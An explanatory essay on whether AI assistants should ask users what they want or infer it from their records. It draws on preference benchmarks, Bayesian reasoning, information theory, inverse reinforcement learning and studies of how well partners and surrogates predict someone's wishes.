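# Asking People What They Want or Inferring It, as AI Grows More Intelligent

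## Two ways to learn what someone wants

An AI assistant is a program that carries out requests made in ordinary language, by writing something or by operating apps and websites for the user. People rarely spell out everything they want, so the assistant has to find out the rest, either by asking or by inferring it from what it already knows about the person. AI systems have become much better at working things out, and people who study them disagree about whether a sufficiently intelligent assistant would still need to ask.

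Suppose a woman sends her assistant the message "book us somewhere nice for Friday". The assistant has two years of her restaurant bookings and can open her calendar. It can learn some of what she wants by *inferring*, which means estimating it from evidence it already has. Nearly all her Friday bookings were for two, so "us" probably means her and her partner, and the prices she has paid before give a rough idea of "nice". It can learn other details by *observing*, which means gathering new evidence about her without asking her a question. For example, it might check her calendar and find a Friday meeting that ends at seven. But suppose she would also like a quiet corner, because an employer abroad has offered her a job and she plans to tell her partner over dinner. She has told nobody and written nothing down, so the assistant can learn this only by *asking*, which means putting a question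 to her and using the reply as evidence or as an instruction.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone assistants on requests like hers. One of its 130 tasks reads "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". A log of 3,051 past events in an invented user's life shows which restaurant is the usual one. The log doesn't show the time or the size of the party, and a simulated user gives those only if the assistant asks. The researchers call details like the restaurant "inferable" and details like the time and party size "ask-only". Giving the model Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events from the log, instead of none, raised its score on inferable details from 35% to 63%. Giving it the full log raised that score no further. Its score on ask-only details barely changed however much history it had.

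That last result is partly due to the test's design, because human reviewers had made sure that the log did not reveal the ask-only answers. Outside a test, nobody sorts the details beforehand, so the assistant has to judge which ones it can learn from its records and which it needs to ask about. *UserToolBench* (2026), a similar test, names two mistakes an assistant can make here. Over-inference means acting on assumptions that the evidence does not support, and excessive clarification means asking about things the person's history already shows.

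A single message can also mix the two methods. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes an example about a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists its assumptions (non-stop flights, three nights in a hotel, a budget of $4,000) and asks the traveller to correct them. The assistant infers most of what the traveller wants, then asks in order to check its inferences.

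### Wants, instructions, choices and wellbeing

From here on, a *want* means what a person would like the assistant to bring about. It is easy to confuse with three other things.

An instruction is what a person said. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel retells the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that.

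A person's choices are evidence of what they want, but often poor evidence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that someone may click on a link even though doing so neither benefits them nor reflects their values.

Wellbeing is what is good for a person, whether or not they want it. The woman may want a second bottle of wine on Friday even if drinking it would leave her worse off the next day.

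Gabriel treats these as rival targets for an AI system and finds fault with each. A person's wants, for instance, can be harmful or based on ignorance. Developers tend to combine the targets. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several options, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content. Anthropic also wants the model to give weight to the user's wellbeing and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

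In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) imagines an assistant that goes out to buy apples for someone who prefers oranges. He calls this assistant aligned because it is trying to do what the person wants, even though it is mistaken about what that is. He writes that whether it should have asked first depends on factors such as how much the decision matters to the person, how confident the assistant is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. The dispute over asking and inferring assumes that the assistant already has this good motive.

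### Reasoning about an uncertain want

The standard way for an assistant to quantify its uncertainty about what someone wants is to list the possible wants and give each a probability, so that the probabilities add up to one. In the restaurant case, suppose she wants either a table at her usual place or a special night out. Going by past Fridays, the assistant starts at 80% for the usual place and 20% for the special night.

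An AI with no history to go by needs another starting point. OpenAI in effect provides one in its guidance, which directs models to assume that users have roughly the goals of an average, reasonable person and to avoid asking trivial questions.

Then evidence comes in. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities, multiplies the starting probability of each want by how likely the evidence would be if that want were the true one, and rescales the results so that they again add up to one:

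P(want | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | want) × P(want)

Say the woman uses "nice" in three out of four requests for a special night and in one out of four ordinary requests. The usual place gets 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 and the special night gets 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. After rescaling, the probability of the usual place has dropped from 80% to about 57%, and the probability of a special night has risen from 20% to about 43%.

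To act on these probabilities, the assistant also needs to know the *utility* of each outcome, a number for how good it is for the person. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a dinner that matches what she wants is worth 10. If she hoped for a special night and gets the usual place, the dinner is worth 0. If she hoped for the usual place and gets somewhere grander, it is worth 4, since she has overpaid but eaten well. Booking the usual place then has an expected utility of about 5.7 and booking the grand one about 6.6, so the grand restaurant is the better choice even though she probably does not want it.

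Researchers have used flight booking to study this kind of reasoning. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), the assistant represents a customer as a set of weights on price, carrier and other features of a flight. It updates its probabilities over those weights after each thing the customer says, and has to book well from new lists of flights that the customer has given no instructions about. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) uses the customer's choices as evidence instead. The assistant recommends one of three flights, learns which one the user preferred, updates its beliefs and tries again. The paper compares language models with an ideal assistant that follows Bayes' rule, looking at both the flights they recommend and their beliefs about the user. Both comparisons are needed because a model can recommend the right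 flight while holding quite wrong beliefs about the user.

Learning from choices takes one more ingredient, an assumption about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person makes choice c grows with its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. When β is 1 and one option is one unit better than the other, the person picks it about 2.7 times as often. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the formula is too simple because human errors follow patterns. For instance, people are averse to losses, and their answers change with the wording of the options. An assistant that treats such errors as random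 noise will draw the wrong conclusion about what the person wanted.

*Entropy* measures how much uncertainty is left. To compute it, take each possible want, multiply its probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A choice among eight equally likely restaurants has three bits of entropy, which three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would resolve. In the example, the assistant's entropy rose from 0.72 bits to 0.99 after it read "nice", so a particular piece of evidence can leave an assistant less certain. On average, however, evidence cannot increase entropy. The expected entropy in the example is 0.60 bits when requests with and without "nice" are weighted by how often she sends each. Entropy doesn't account for stakes. A bit of doubt about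 dessert counts as much as a bit of doubt about a nut allergy, so an assistant deciding what to do also needs expected utility.

### Missing information or weak reasoning

Assistants often get wants wrong, and there are two rival explanations.

According to the *missing-information diagnosis*, they err because they lack facts that only the person has. Everything the assistant knows about the woman in the example is consistent with her wanting any of several things, which call for different bookings. Even an assistant that reasoned perfectly couldn't be sure which one she wanted, and would sometimes book the wrong table.

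According to the *weak-reasoning diagnosis*, the assistant already has almost enough evidence to tell what she meant. A perceptive friend who read the same messages and bookings would know. The assistant errs because it overlooks something, fails to connect two facts, or weighs them wrongly, and a more intelligent assistant would not make these mistakes.

The restaurant example shows how the two kinds of error add up. If the assistant knew for certain what she wanted, it could always score 10. The best it can do on its evidence is about 6.6. The missing 3.4 points are its information limit, the error that remains when it has used all available evidence perfectly. They are also the value of information here, since a question that settled which dinner she wanted would recover them. A clumsier assistant that simply books for the likelier want scores 5.7, and the further 0.9 points it loses are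 its reasoning shortfall. Everyone can accept that both kinds of error exist. The disagreement is over which accounts for most of the errors that matter, and so over which errors will remain when reasoning has become very good.

A person's behaviour rarely gives enough information to identify what they want. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the underdetermination problem. Many different values are consistent with any given behaviour, so an AI that learns from behaviour may settle on the wrong ones. For example, a woman's restaurant bookings over two years would look the same whether she loves Italian food or goes along with a partner who does.

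The psychologist Steven Pinker (2018) gives the bluntest version of the weak-reasoning diagnosis in *We're told to fear robots*. He is answering the fear that a superintelligent machine might follow an order so literally that it causes a disaster. He argues that working out what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence, so a machine smart enough to be dangerous would not make such elementary mistakes. His example of such a mistake is a robot in a television comedy that is told to "kill the light" and shoots the lamp. The argument is persuasive about the meaning of words, but less so about the corner table, where the assistant understands every word and still lacks a fact. Pinker also says that a mind gains knowledge by testing explanations against reality, and that running an algorithm faster is no substitute, which is close to what the other side believes.

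Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, also suggests that statistical learning might work better than asking people to state their values as rules. He cites a survey of the psychological literature which concluded that people cannot accurately write down their own values. But learning human values statistically would require powerful AI, and he saw this as circular because making powerful AI ethical requires knowledge of human values.

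The diagnoses imply different results if increasingly capable models are given the same records and requests. If missing information is the main obstacle, errors fall for a while and then level off well above zero. Even the best model still has to ask about Friday, and one sentence from the woman helps it more than another generation of progress would. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* expects the problem to get worse as AI grows more powerful, because an AI that can influence more outcomes needs an accurate picture of more of them, so gaps in its knowledge of people matter more. If weak reasoning is the main obstacle, errors keep falling towards zero, and good assistants ask less and less because they can work out what earlier models had to ask.

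Both diagnoses are compatible with today's models improving for some time, so a better score from a newer model does not show which is right. Everyday experience doesn't either, because newer assistants usually have longer memories and more access to mail and calendars, which give them more evidence as well as more intelligence. A fair comparison has to give older and newer models the same evidence.

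It also has to record what the assistant knew when it went wrong. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for six AI systems that managed simulated household affairs over 60 days, handling problems such as an insurance premium that the insurer lists as unpaid although the bank has a receipt. Of 2,096 failures, 49.5% came after the system had obtained all the key facts in time. *OptionWorld* also attributes 30.2% of the 1,936 failures it sorted by cause to gaps in information. But that category includes both facts the system never obtained and facts it read but failed to retain or combine with others, and the second kind is poor use of evidence. The tasks also depended largely on records and replies from institutions, while the missing-information diagnosis is about what a person has in mind.

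Some errors fit both descriptions. One assistant that Ning and colleagues tested had to book a round trip for which the user had given no dates. It never treated the dates as something to decide and left the app's pre-filled dates in place. The dates were ask-only, so the assistant could not have inferred them from the log, but better reasoning could have led it to notice the gap and ask.

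## What reasoning can and cannot recover from existing evidence

The missing-information diagnosis rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Whatever an assistant concludes about a want, it works out from the evidence it has.
2. Working things out cannot add information about the want that the evidence lacks.
3. For many wants that matter, the evidence fits several possibilities about equally well.
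4. The person can supply what is missing in a short answer.

If all four claims hold, an assistant that relies only on its existing evidence will keep getting some of people's wants wrong however intelligent it becomes, and asking a few questions would correct those errors. The claims about inference are close to mathematical truths. Most of the disagreement is about the factual questions of whether people's records leave so much open and whether short answers are enough.

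### Two kinds of error

Let W stand for the want and E for the assistant's evidence. E covers the person's messages and history, and also whatever the assistant has learned about people in general. The information limit is then the average error of the best possible rule for turning E into a guess about W, and an actual assistant adds its reasoning shortfall:

average error = information limit + reasoning shortfall

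Researchers who predict human behaviour divide up error in the same way. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) uses the term "irreducible error" for the error that even the best possible rule would make with a given set of inputs. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), which is about predicting how people's lives turn out, adds the term "learning error" for the rest. Irreducible error depends only on what someone is trying to predict and from which inputs, while learning error also depends on the method of prediction, which may be an algorithm, a human expert or a mixture. Replacing an assistant with a more intelligent one that has the same evidence can therefore reduce only the learning error.

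The word "irreducible" is slightly misleading, though, because *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) points out that error is irreducible only relative to a particular set of information. An outcome that nobody can predict from one set of data may be easy to predict from another. When the woman who wants a table for Friday gives her assistant access to her calendar, the lowest error it can reach drops. So the argument shows that a stuck assistant needs new evidence, but not that it must get that evidence by asking, since observing may also provide it.

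### The data-processing inequality

The claim that computation adds no information has a short proof. It uses *mutual information*, which is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(W; E) = H(W) − H(W | E)

H(W) is the entropy of the want before the evidence is known, and H(W | E) is the average entropy afterwards. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, illustrates this with a playing card. The suit of a card drawn at random has two bits of entropy. Learning that the card is red leaves two possible suits and one bit of entropy, so the colour carries one bit of information about the suit. The number on the card carries no information about the suit, because every suit has the same numbers.

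Now let Z be anything the assistant works out from E, such as a summary, a personality profile or a thousand pages of deliberation. The *data-processing inequality* is

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; E)

To prove it, count the information that E and Z jointly carry about W. The total is the same whether E or Z comes first:

I(W; E) + I(W; Z | E) = I(W; Z) + I(W; E | Z)

The term I(W; Z | E) is the information Z adds about W for someone who already has E. It is zero because that person could have worked out Z unaided. The term I(W; E | Z) is the information E adds about W for someone who has only Z. It cannot be negative because the person can ignore E if it is useless. So I(W; Z) cannot exceed I(W; E). In the words of *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data."

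If an assistant simulates asking the woman about Friday, the simulated reply carries no more information about what she wants than E does, even if the assistant's model of her is excellent. This follows from the inequality, because the assistant has to build the simulation from E. If E leaves two answers open, the simulation will produce one of them, and an assistant that acts on that answer cannot tell whether it is the one she would give.

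### Twenty yes-or-no wants

Suppose the woman asks her assistant to book a holiday, and the booking depends on 20 yes-or-no details, such as whether she wants a balcony and whether she wants to hire a car. Yes and no are equally likely for each detail, and no answer gives a clue to the others. There are therefore 2²⁰ equally likely combinations, a little over a million, or 20 bits of entropy. Her past bookings settle 12 of the details and have no bearing on the other eight.

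This leaves 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations. Any reasoner, however intelligent, picks the right one 1 time in 256. Eight yes-or-no questions settle the matter completely. Each one doubles the chance of a fully correct booking, so after four questions it is 1 in 16. Clever choice of questions doesn't help, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 128 combinations. (An open question might do it at once, if she replied with a full description of the holiday she had in mind.)

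The perfect reasoner's score depends on whether a test counts single details or whole holidays. It guesses four of the eight open details right on average, so it gets 16 of the 20 details right. A test that scored each detail separately would give it 80%, even though it books exactly the holiday she wants less than half a percent of the time.

Now take a weaker assistant that notices only nine of the 12 details that her bookings settle. It has to guess the other 11 and gets 5.5 of them wrong on average. Four of those errors are the information limit, and the other 1.5 are the reasoning shortfall. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* proposes a way to express how close a predictor has come to the best achievable result:

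completeness = (baseline error − predictor's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

If the baseline is tossing a coin for all 20 details, which produces 10 errors on average, the weaker assistant's completeness is (10 − 5.5) / (10 − 4) = 0.75. Better reasoning could raise it to 1, but four errors would remain. The weaker assistant also cannot distinguish the three details it overlooked from the eight that the record leaves open, so it would have to ask her about all 11 to be sure of the booking. Better reasoning could spare her the three questions whose answers are already in the record, but not the other eight.

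The best achievable error is known by construction in the example, but researchers have to estimate it for real wants. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a method that suits laboratory data. If many people have faced exactly the same choice, a table of the best prediction for each choice is nearly as accurate as any rule could be. The method fails for most data from outside the laboratory, and it would fail for personal assistants, since no two people have the same history. In those cases, researchers can only compare a model with the most flexible algorithm available and use that algorithm's error as an estimate of the best achievable error. If every current assistant stops improving at the same error, the cause may be a shared weakness in reasoning, and the best achievable error may be lower.

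### What behaviour leaves open

The holiday bookings had no bearing on eight details. Even a record with plenty of relevant behaviour may not be enough to determine what the person wants.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a person's *reward function* from their behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how good it is for that person. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the whole set of reward functions under which a given pattern of behaviour is the best possible. The set usually contains many functions, and it always includes the one that assigns zero to everything, since that makes all behaviour equally good. Choosing a sensible function from the set requires a further rule that does not come from the behaviour.

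If people always chose well, observing them in more varied situations would help reveal what they want. A woman who eats Italian food every Friday with her partner might eat something else when she travels alone, which would help separate her tastes from her partner's. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that watching a perfectly rational person in every possible environment would reveal their reward function, apart from harmless changes of scale. They show that this no longer works once people make mistakes.

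In their model, a person has a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense, habits and biases. The resulting behaviour is π, a complete account of what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

An AI that knows a person's policy π perfectly can predict everything the person will do, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. It still cannot work out the person's reward function R, because for any reward function, some planner would turn it into exactly the same behaviour.

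Suppose the woman orders dessert whenever a waiter offers it. She may like dessert and choose what she likes. She may have no feelings about dessert and accept whatever anyone offers. Or she may hate dessert and have a perverse tendency to choose what she likes least. All three explanations predict the same orders, however many dinners we observe. An AI that picks the wrong explanation can also serve her badly. *Regret* is the gap between how well a person does and how well they could have done. Whatever plan the AI follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make the plan's regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

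The perverse explanation sounds absurd, but a preference for simple explanations does not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By that measure, the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it differs only in two minus signs, one on the tastes and one on the planner. The explanation in which she is indifferent is among the simplest, since it consists of little more than a description of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, and present as a conjecture, that a realistic explanation has to be much longer. It would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

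They conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People often agree about what others want, so they must share such assumptions.

This strong result supports asking less than it may seem to, because an answer is behaviour too. A complete account of the woman's behaviour already includes what she would say if asked about dessert, and an AI without normative assumptions would have no more reason to take her answer at face value than to think she meant the opposite. Asking works only if the assistant assumes that she understands the question and answers sincerely. That is fairly modest compared with assuming a full theory of her biases, and it lets one question distinguish between explanations that would fit equally well however many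 more dinners the assistant observed.

### When the answer is too long to give

For some tasks, no short answer is enough. Two sisters might ask an assistant to divide 30 things from their parents' house in a way that maximizes the total value to both of them. How much a sister values one thing may depend on what else she has. A desk may be worth more with its chair, and a second clock may be worth nothing. To describe her wants completely, each sister would have to value every possible bundle, and 30 things form more than a billion bundles.

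Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that when two people divide L items, any procedure that is certain to find the best division must communicate at least 2^L − 1 numbers, as many as a full description of one person's values. This is because the messages must name a division and also establish a price for every bundle, such that each person would choose their own share at those prices. Different values require different price lists, so a procedure that works for all possible values must be able to communicate the full range of lists.

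The bound holds even if both sisters are honest. It counts only what they communicate and allows unlimited calculation, so a faster computer would not lower it. It also applies to checking an answer. Even an oracle that already knew the best division would have to announce the prices to prove to an outsider that the division was the best. An assistant could guess the right division, but in general it could not be sure of its guess without an enormous amount of communication.

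Accepting a rougher division is of limited help. If the assistant gives everything to the sister who values the whole lot more, each sister has to report only one number, and the result is always worth at least half of the best possible total. Nisan and Segal show that any procedure guaranteed to do better than half needs a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of things. For 30 things, their lower bound is about 155 million bits. For at least some probability distributions of the sisters' values, doing better than half on average also takes exponential communication.

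This is as much a problem for asking as for inferring, since nobody will answer a billion questions. According to Nisan and Segal, the only way around it is to know beforehand that the preferences belong to some limited class. If the 30 things are bottles of the same wine, each sister cares only about how many she gets, and 30 numbers describe her wants completely. If the things are different but are substitutes in a certain technical sense, one price per item is enough. An assistant that could infer from existing evidence what kind of preferences the sisters had could replace an impossibly long interview with a short one.

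### How much a strong reasoner could extract

Defenders of the weak-reasoning diagnosis can accept the data-processing inequality, because they claim that the existing evidence contains far more information than anyone has extracted from it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, made the case for this in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the average human IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second, in a pattern timed for viewers on Earth. The flickering lasts a month and a half and yields about four million bits. A second batch arrives ten years later. By then people have worked out that the bits may be a picture of a world with five dimensions, and they derive much of its physics from the later pictures. The senders turn out to be unintelligent and very slow beings who are trying to teach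 humanity their sign for "rock". Humanity has had a long time to think about every frame, and already understands the senders well enough to plan its escape.

Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the evidence he had. An ideal reasoner watching webcam video of a falling apple, he wrote, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He granted that inference has a limit, because one bit of evidence cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and a bit uncorrelated with something gives no information about it. But he thought people wrongly assumed that this limit must be near human performance.

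A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal replied in 2023 that an AI could not infer so much from watching the apple. From a few frames, it might work out that objects exist in three dimensions and that this one is speeding up. It could not tell that masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other, and a light breeze pushes them billions of times harder than their mutual gravity does. A camera on an accelerating spaceship would also record the same fall. More frames soon stop helping, because the 2,001st adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Physicists discovered gravity's finer details with instruments built to isolate one effect at a time, and titotal's general point is that observations have to suit the question. The reply takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would find these theories likely, but he claimed only that general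 relativity would be among the hypotheses the AI considered.

The difference matters for wants because a good question is about a possibility that is on the list but unconfirmed. The woman with the unannounced job offer from abroad, for example, may have looked up rents in another city. Suppose that one Friday dinner in 200 is an occasion for major private news, and that such searches are 30 times as likely before one of those dinners as before any other. By Bayes' rule, the probability of major news rises from 0.5% to about 13%. The ideal reasoner thinks of this possibility, which a weaker assistant would have missed, but correctly still considers it unlikely.

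The ideal reasoner may nonetheless do the right thing. A quiet corner table costs nothing extra and suits an ordinary dinner too, so the reasoner can book one without knowing about the job. Even when many bits of information about a person's wants can't be recovered, the person may lose little, as long as some option works well for all the likely wants. No such option exists when the wants call for incompatible actions, such as visiting two different cities on the same weekend.

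Physics may also be a poor model for people. The laws of nature are short and hold everywhere, so millions of observations all provide evidence about the same few equations. The holiday in the earlier example instead involves 20 unrelated facts that each need their own evidence. How much inference can achieve depends on where people's real wants lie between these extremes.

### Wants that go together

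Real wants are easier to predict than 20 unrelated coin tosses. Most people would like a room with a window, and someone who brings small children probably wants an early dinner. An assistant that has learned such patterns from millions of people starts with a great deal of evidence about a person it has never met.

If the assistant in the holiday example can predict each of the eight open details with 90% confidence from what similar travellers want, its chance of getting all eight right rises from 1 in 256 to about 43%, and the remaining uncertainty falls from eight bits to less than four. The details may also depend on each other. If all eight follow from whether she wants a beach or a city, the assistant needs to ask only one question.

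None of this violates the data-processing inequality, because E includes facts about other people. But it does weaken the main premise of the missing-information argument, that the evidence leaves many possibilities about equally likely. Anyone who counts only a person's own records as evidence will overestimate how much information is missing.

When an assistant relies on what other travellers want, 57% of travellers get a holiday with something wrong, even if the assistant is 90% confident about each detail. The errors also fall repeatedly on the same people. If nine travellers in ten want a balcony, an assistant that follows the majority will book one for the tenth every time, until her own record or an answer from her outweighs the average. This arithmetic cannot show how often predictions about individuals are right, but researchers have measured that.

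### What computing does add

Another reply is that the inequality describes a reasoner with unlimited computing power, which no real assistant has. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that for a reasoner with limited power, computation can create usable information. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. By the inequality's measure, it ended up with only the information already in the rules of chess and its training procedure. Yet a person who has only the rules does not know how to play like AlphaZero, and the program needed thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips to learn how.

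In the same way, two years of receipts may be enough to determine what the woman considers a "nice" restaurant, even though nobody could tell by looking at them. A more intelligent assistant can make real progress by working it out.

One of Finzi and colleagues' experiments shows both kinds of error. They took a row of 32 cells, each randomly on or off, and updated it four times using a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and its neighbours'. Then they trained a language model to predict the final row from the starting row, with some of the starting cells hidden. The model's error fell as they spent more computing power on training, then levelled off at one bit per hidden cell, because the visible cells gave no information about the hidden ones. The computing power needed to reach that level grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

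The experiment also suggests that questions can be useful even when the evidence settles the answer, a case the missing-information argument leaves out. If getting the last bit of value out of the evidence takes an exponential amount of computing, asking the person may be more efficient.

A strong enough reasoner can work out from the rules of chess which moves win, but not whether a particular player would rather win slowly or take risks for an exciting game. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who said that a model able to predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective novel must have worked it out from the evidence. But a novelist includes that evidence so that readers can solve the crime. A person's bank statements aren't written to reveal what she wants, so they may not contain enough evidence to infer it.

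### Language models and ordinary wishes

The best evidence for the weak-reasoning diagnosis comes from language models. In an old thought experiment by Yudkowsky, someone asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building, and the machine hurls her out. The wisher wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things too obvious to mention. The story seemed to show that somebody would have to spell out all those conditions, which nobody could do.

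GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, handled ordinary requests of this sort without any such list. It usually did what people meant, and it judged which outcomes were good or bad about as well as an average person. Some writers on AI safety took this as a sign that specifying human values was easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected. Yudkowsky answered that he had never doubted that a superintelligent machine would understand people, and that the hard part was making it care. His critics replied that machines had gained this understanding long before superintelligence, early enough for developers to use it to set a machine's goals.

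Much of that disagreement is about motive, but a well-meaning assistant may still not know which restaurant to book. The success of language models is impressive but mixed evidence about asking and inferring. It shows that a system can learn an enormous number of unstated conditions without asking about each one. Pinker's confidence that a smart machine would understand what a speaker means looks well founded for requests like the one about the burning building.

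The models' success, however, came from more evidence as well as a better ability to use it. They learned from a vast body of text in which people describe what they want, complain about what they got and explain each other's mistakes. This text may also supply much of what Armstrong and Mindermann found missing, because it is full of human judgements about which behaviour reflects a real want and which is a lapse. Developers who train a model to follow those judgements are in effect giving it normative assumptions.

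The text mostly contains what people have in common. A model can learn from it that nobody wants their mother thrown out of a window, but not whether a particular person would like her to move in with them after the fire.

### Which diagnosis fits which wants

Weak reasoning is the better explanation when an assistant violates a want that nearly everyone shares, or one that the person's own record shows repeatedly. For example, in the phone-assistant test by Ning and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B missed details that could be inferred from the log. More intelligence could remove most of those errors.

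When an assistant wrongly infers a private fact, or a free choice among options that suit the person about equally well, missing information is a better explanation than poor reasoning. Nothing in a person's past determines which of two close friends she will invite to the theatre, or what she will name her boat. Information is also missing when her wants changed this morning. A long history may even make the assistant worse at predicting these, if it treats an old habit as settled. Better reasoning cannot supply the missing information, although a better reasoner is more likely to notice that it is guessing.

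Wants that leave faint traces fall under both diagnoses. A stronger reasoner picks up traces that a weaker one misses, which gives it better odds and a shorter list of possibilities. Whether it still has to ask then depends on how bad a mistake would be. Dividing the parents' things also requires both inferring and asking, since the sisters cannot state all their values and the assistant cannot guess them.

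Both diagnoses apply only if the person already has a preference. If the woman has not yet decided whether she would enjoy a week without her phone, she may have no preference that better reasoning or more evidence could recover.

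## How well people and models predict what an individual wants

Experimenters can test whether poor predictions come from weak reasoning or missing information by changing one at a time. If people or AI models predict someone's answers better after thinking harder about what they already know, weak reasoning was limiting them. If they improve only after learning something new about the person, they lacked information.

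### Imagining a partner's view and asking for it

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 24 experiments in which imagining another person's perspective did not consistently help participants judge what that person thought or felt. Of 336 online workers who were told about such experiments, about 68% predicted that it would make the judgements more accurate.

In the first 15 experiments, participants studied pictures or videos of strangers and judged, for example, which emotion a face showed or whether a smile was genuine. Those who tried to take the stranger's perspective worked more slowly and found the task harder. On average they scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than a control group with no special instructions, although the difference was not reliable and they scored higher in one test of fake smiles. In most of the other nine experiments,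 participants predicted what a romantic partner or a new acquaintance would think of films, jokes, artworks, activities or opinions. Perspective taking did not reliably improve these predictions either, even between partners who had been together for years.

Taking another person's perspective can make people rely less on their own views, but that improves their predictions only if the two disagree. Eyal and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming they agreed about everything.

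These experiments varied effort rather than intelligence. The control groups were also trying to work out what someone else thought, so the experiments compared people thinking normally with people thinking somewhat harder. A more intelligent reasoner might notice clues in a partner's history that an average one would miss however hard they tried.

A 25th experiment let some participants get new information from their partners before predicting their opinions. It involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner rated 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale, and the other predicted the ratings. The statements came from a consumer questionnaire that covers such things as having old-fashioned tastes and wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors could use any strategy they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their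 partner's life as if they were living it themselves. The rest spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

| What the predictor did first | Ratings predicted exactly, out of 20 | Average error in scale points | Ratings the predictor believed were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 4.9 | 1.46 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 1.71 | 13.5 |
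| Asked about half the statements | 6.4 to 7.4 | 1.15 to 1.21 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 0.88 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would get about three ratings right. Predictors who had been with their partner for ten years got about two more right, and those who also spent five minutes asking questions got nearly four more than that. Even the predictors who had asked about everything missed more than half the exact ratings, because they had to turn opinions they had heard in conversation into numbers.

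Predictors who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The questionnaire's designers had chosen statements that were unrelated to each other, so predictors could infer almost nothing from one answer about another, as with the holiday with 20 independent details. The result therefore isn't strong evidence that one answer generally reveals little about the next. With related statements, asking a few questions might also have improved predictions about the rest.

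The predictors also had little idea how well they were doing. Those who had imagined their partner's day thought they had predicted more than 13 ratings exactly, but they had predicted four. Those who had asked about everything were only slightly more confident, although they did twice as well. An assistant with the same fault could not reliably tell when it needed to ask.

### When nobody can ask the person

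Doctors often treat patients who are unconscious or too confused to decide for themselves. Most American states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test how well surrogates do this by asking patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical illnesses, separately asking surrogates to predict those choices, and comparing the answers.

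*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that surrogates correctly predict which treatment a patient would want about 68% of the time. That figure comes from 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and most of the scenarios involved life-sustaining treatment. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy either.

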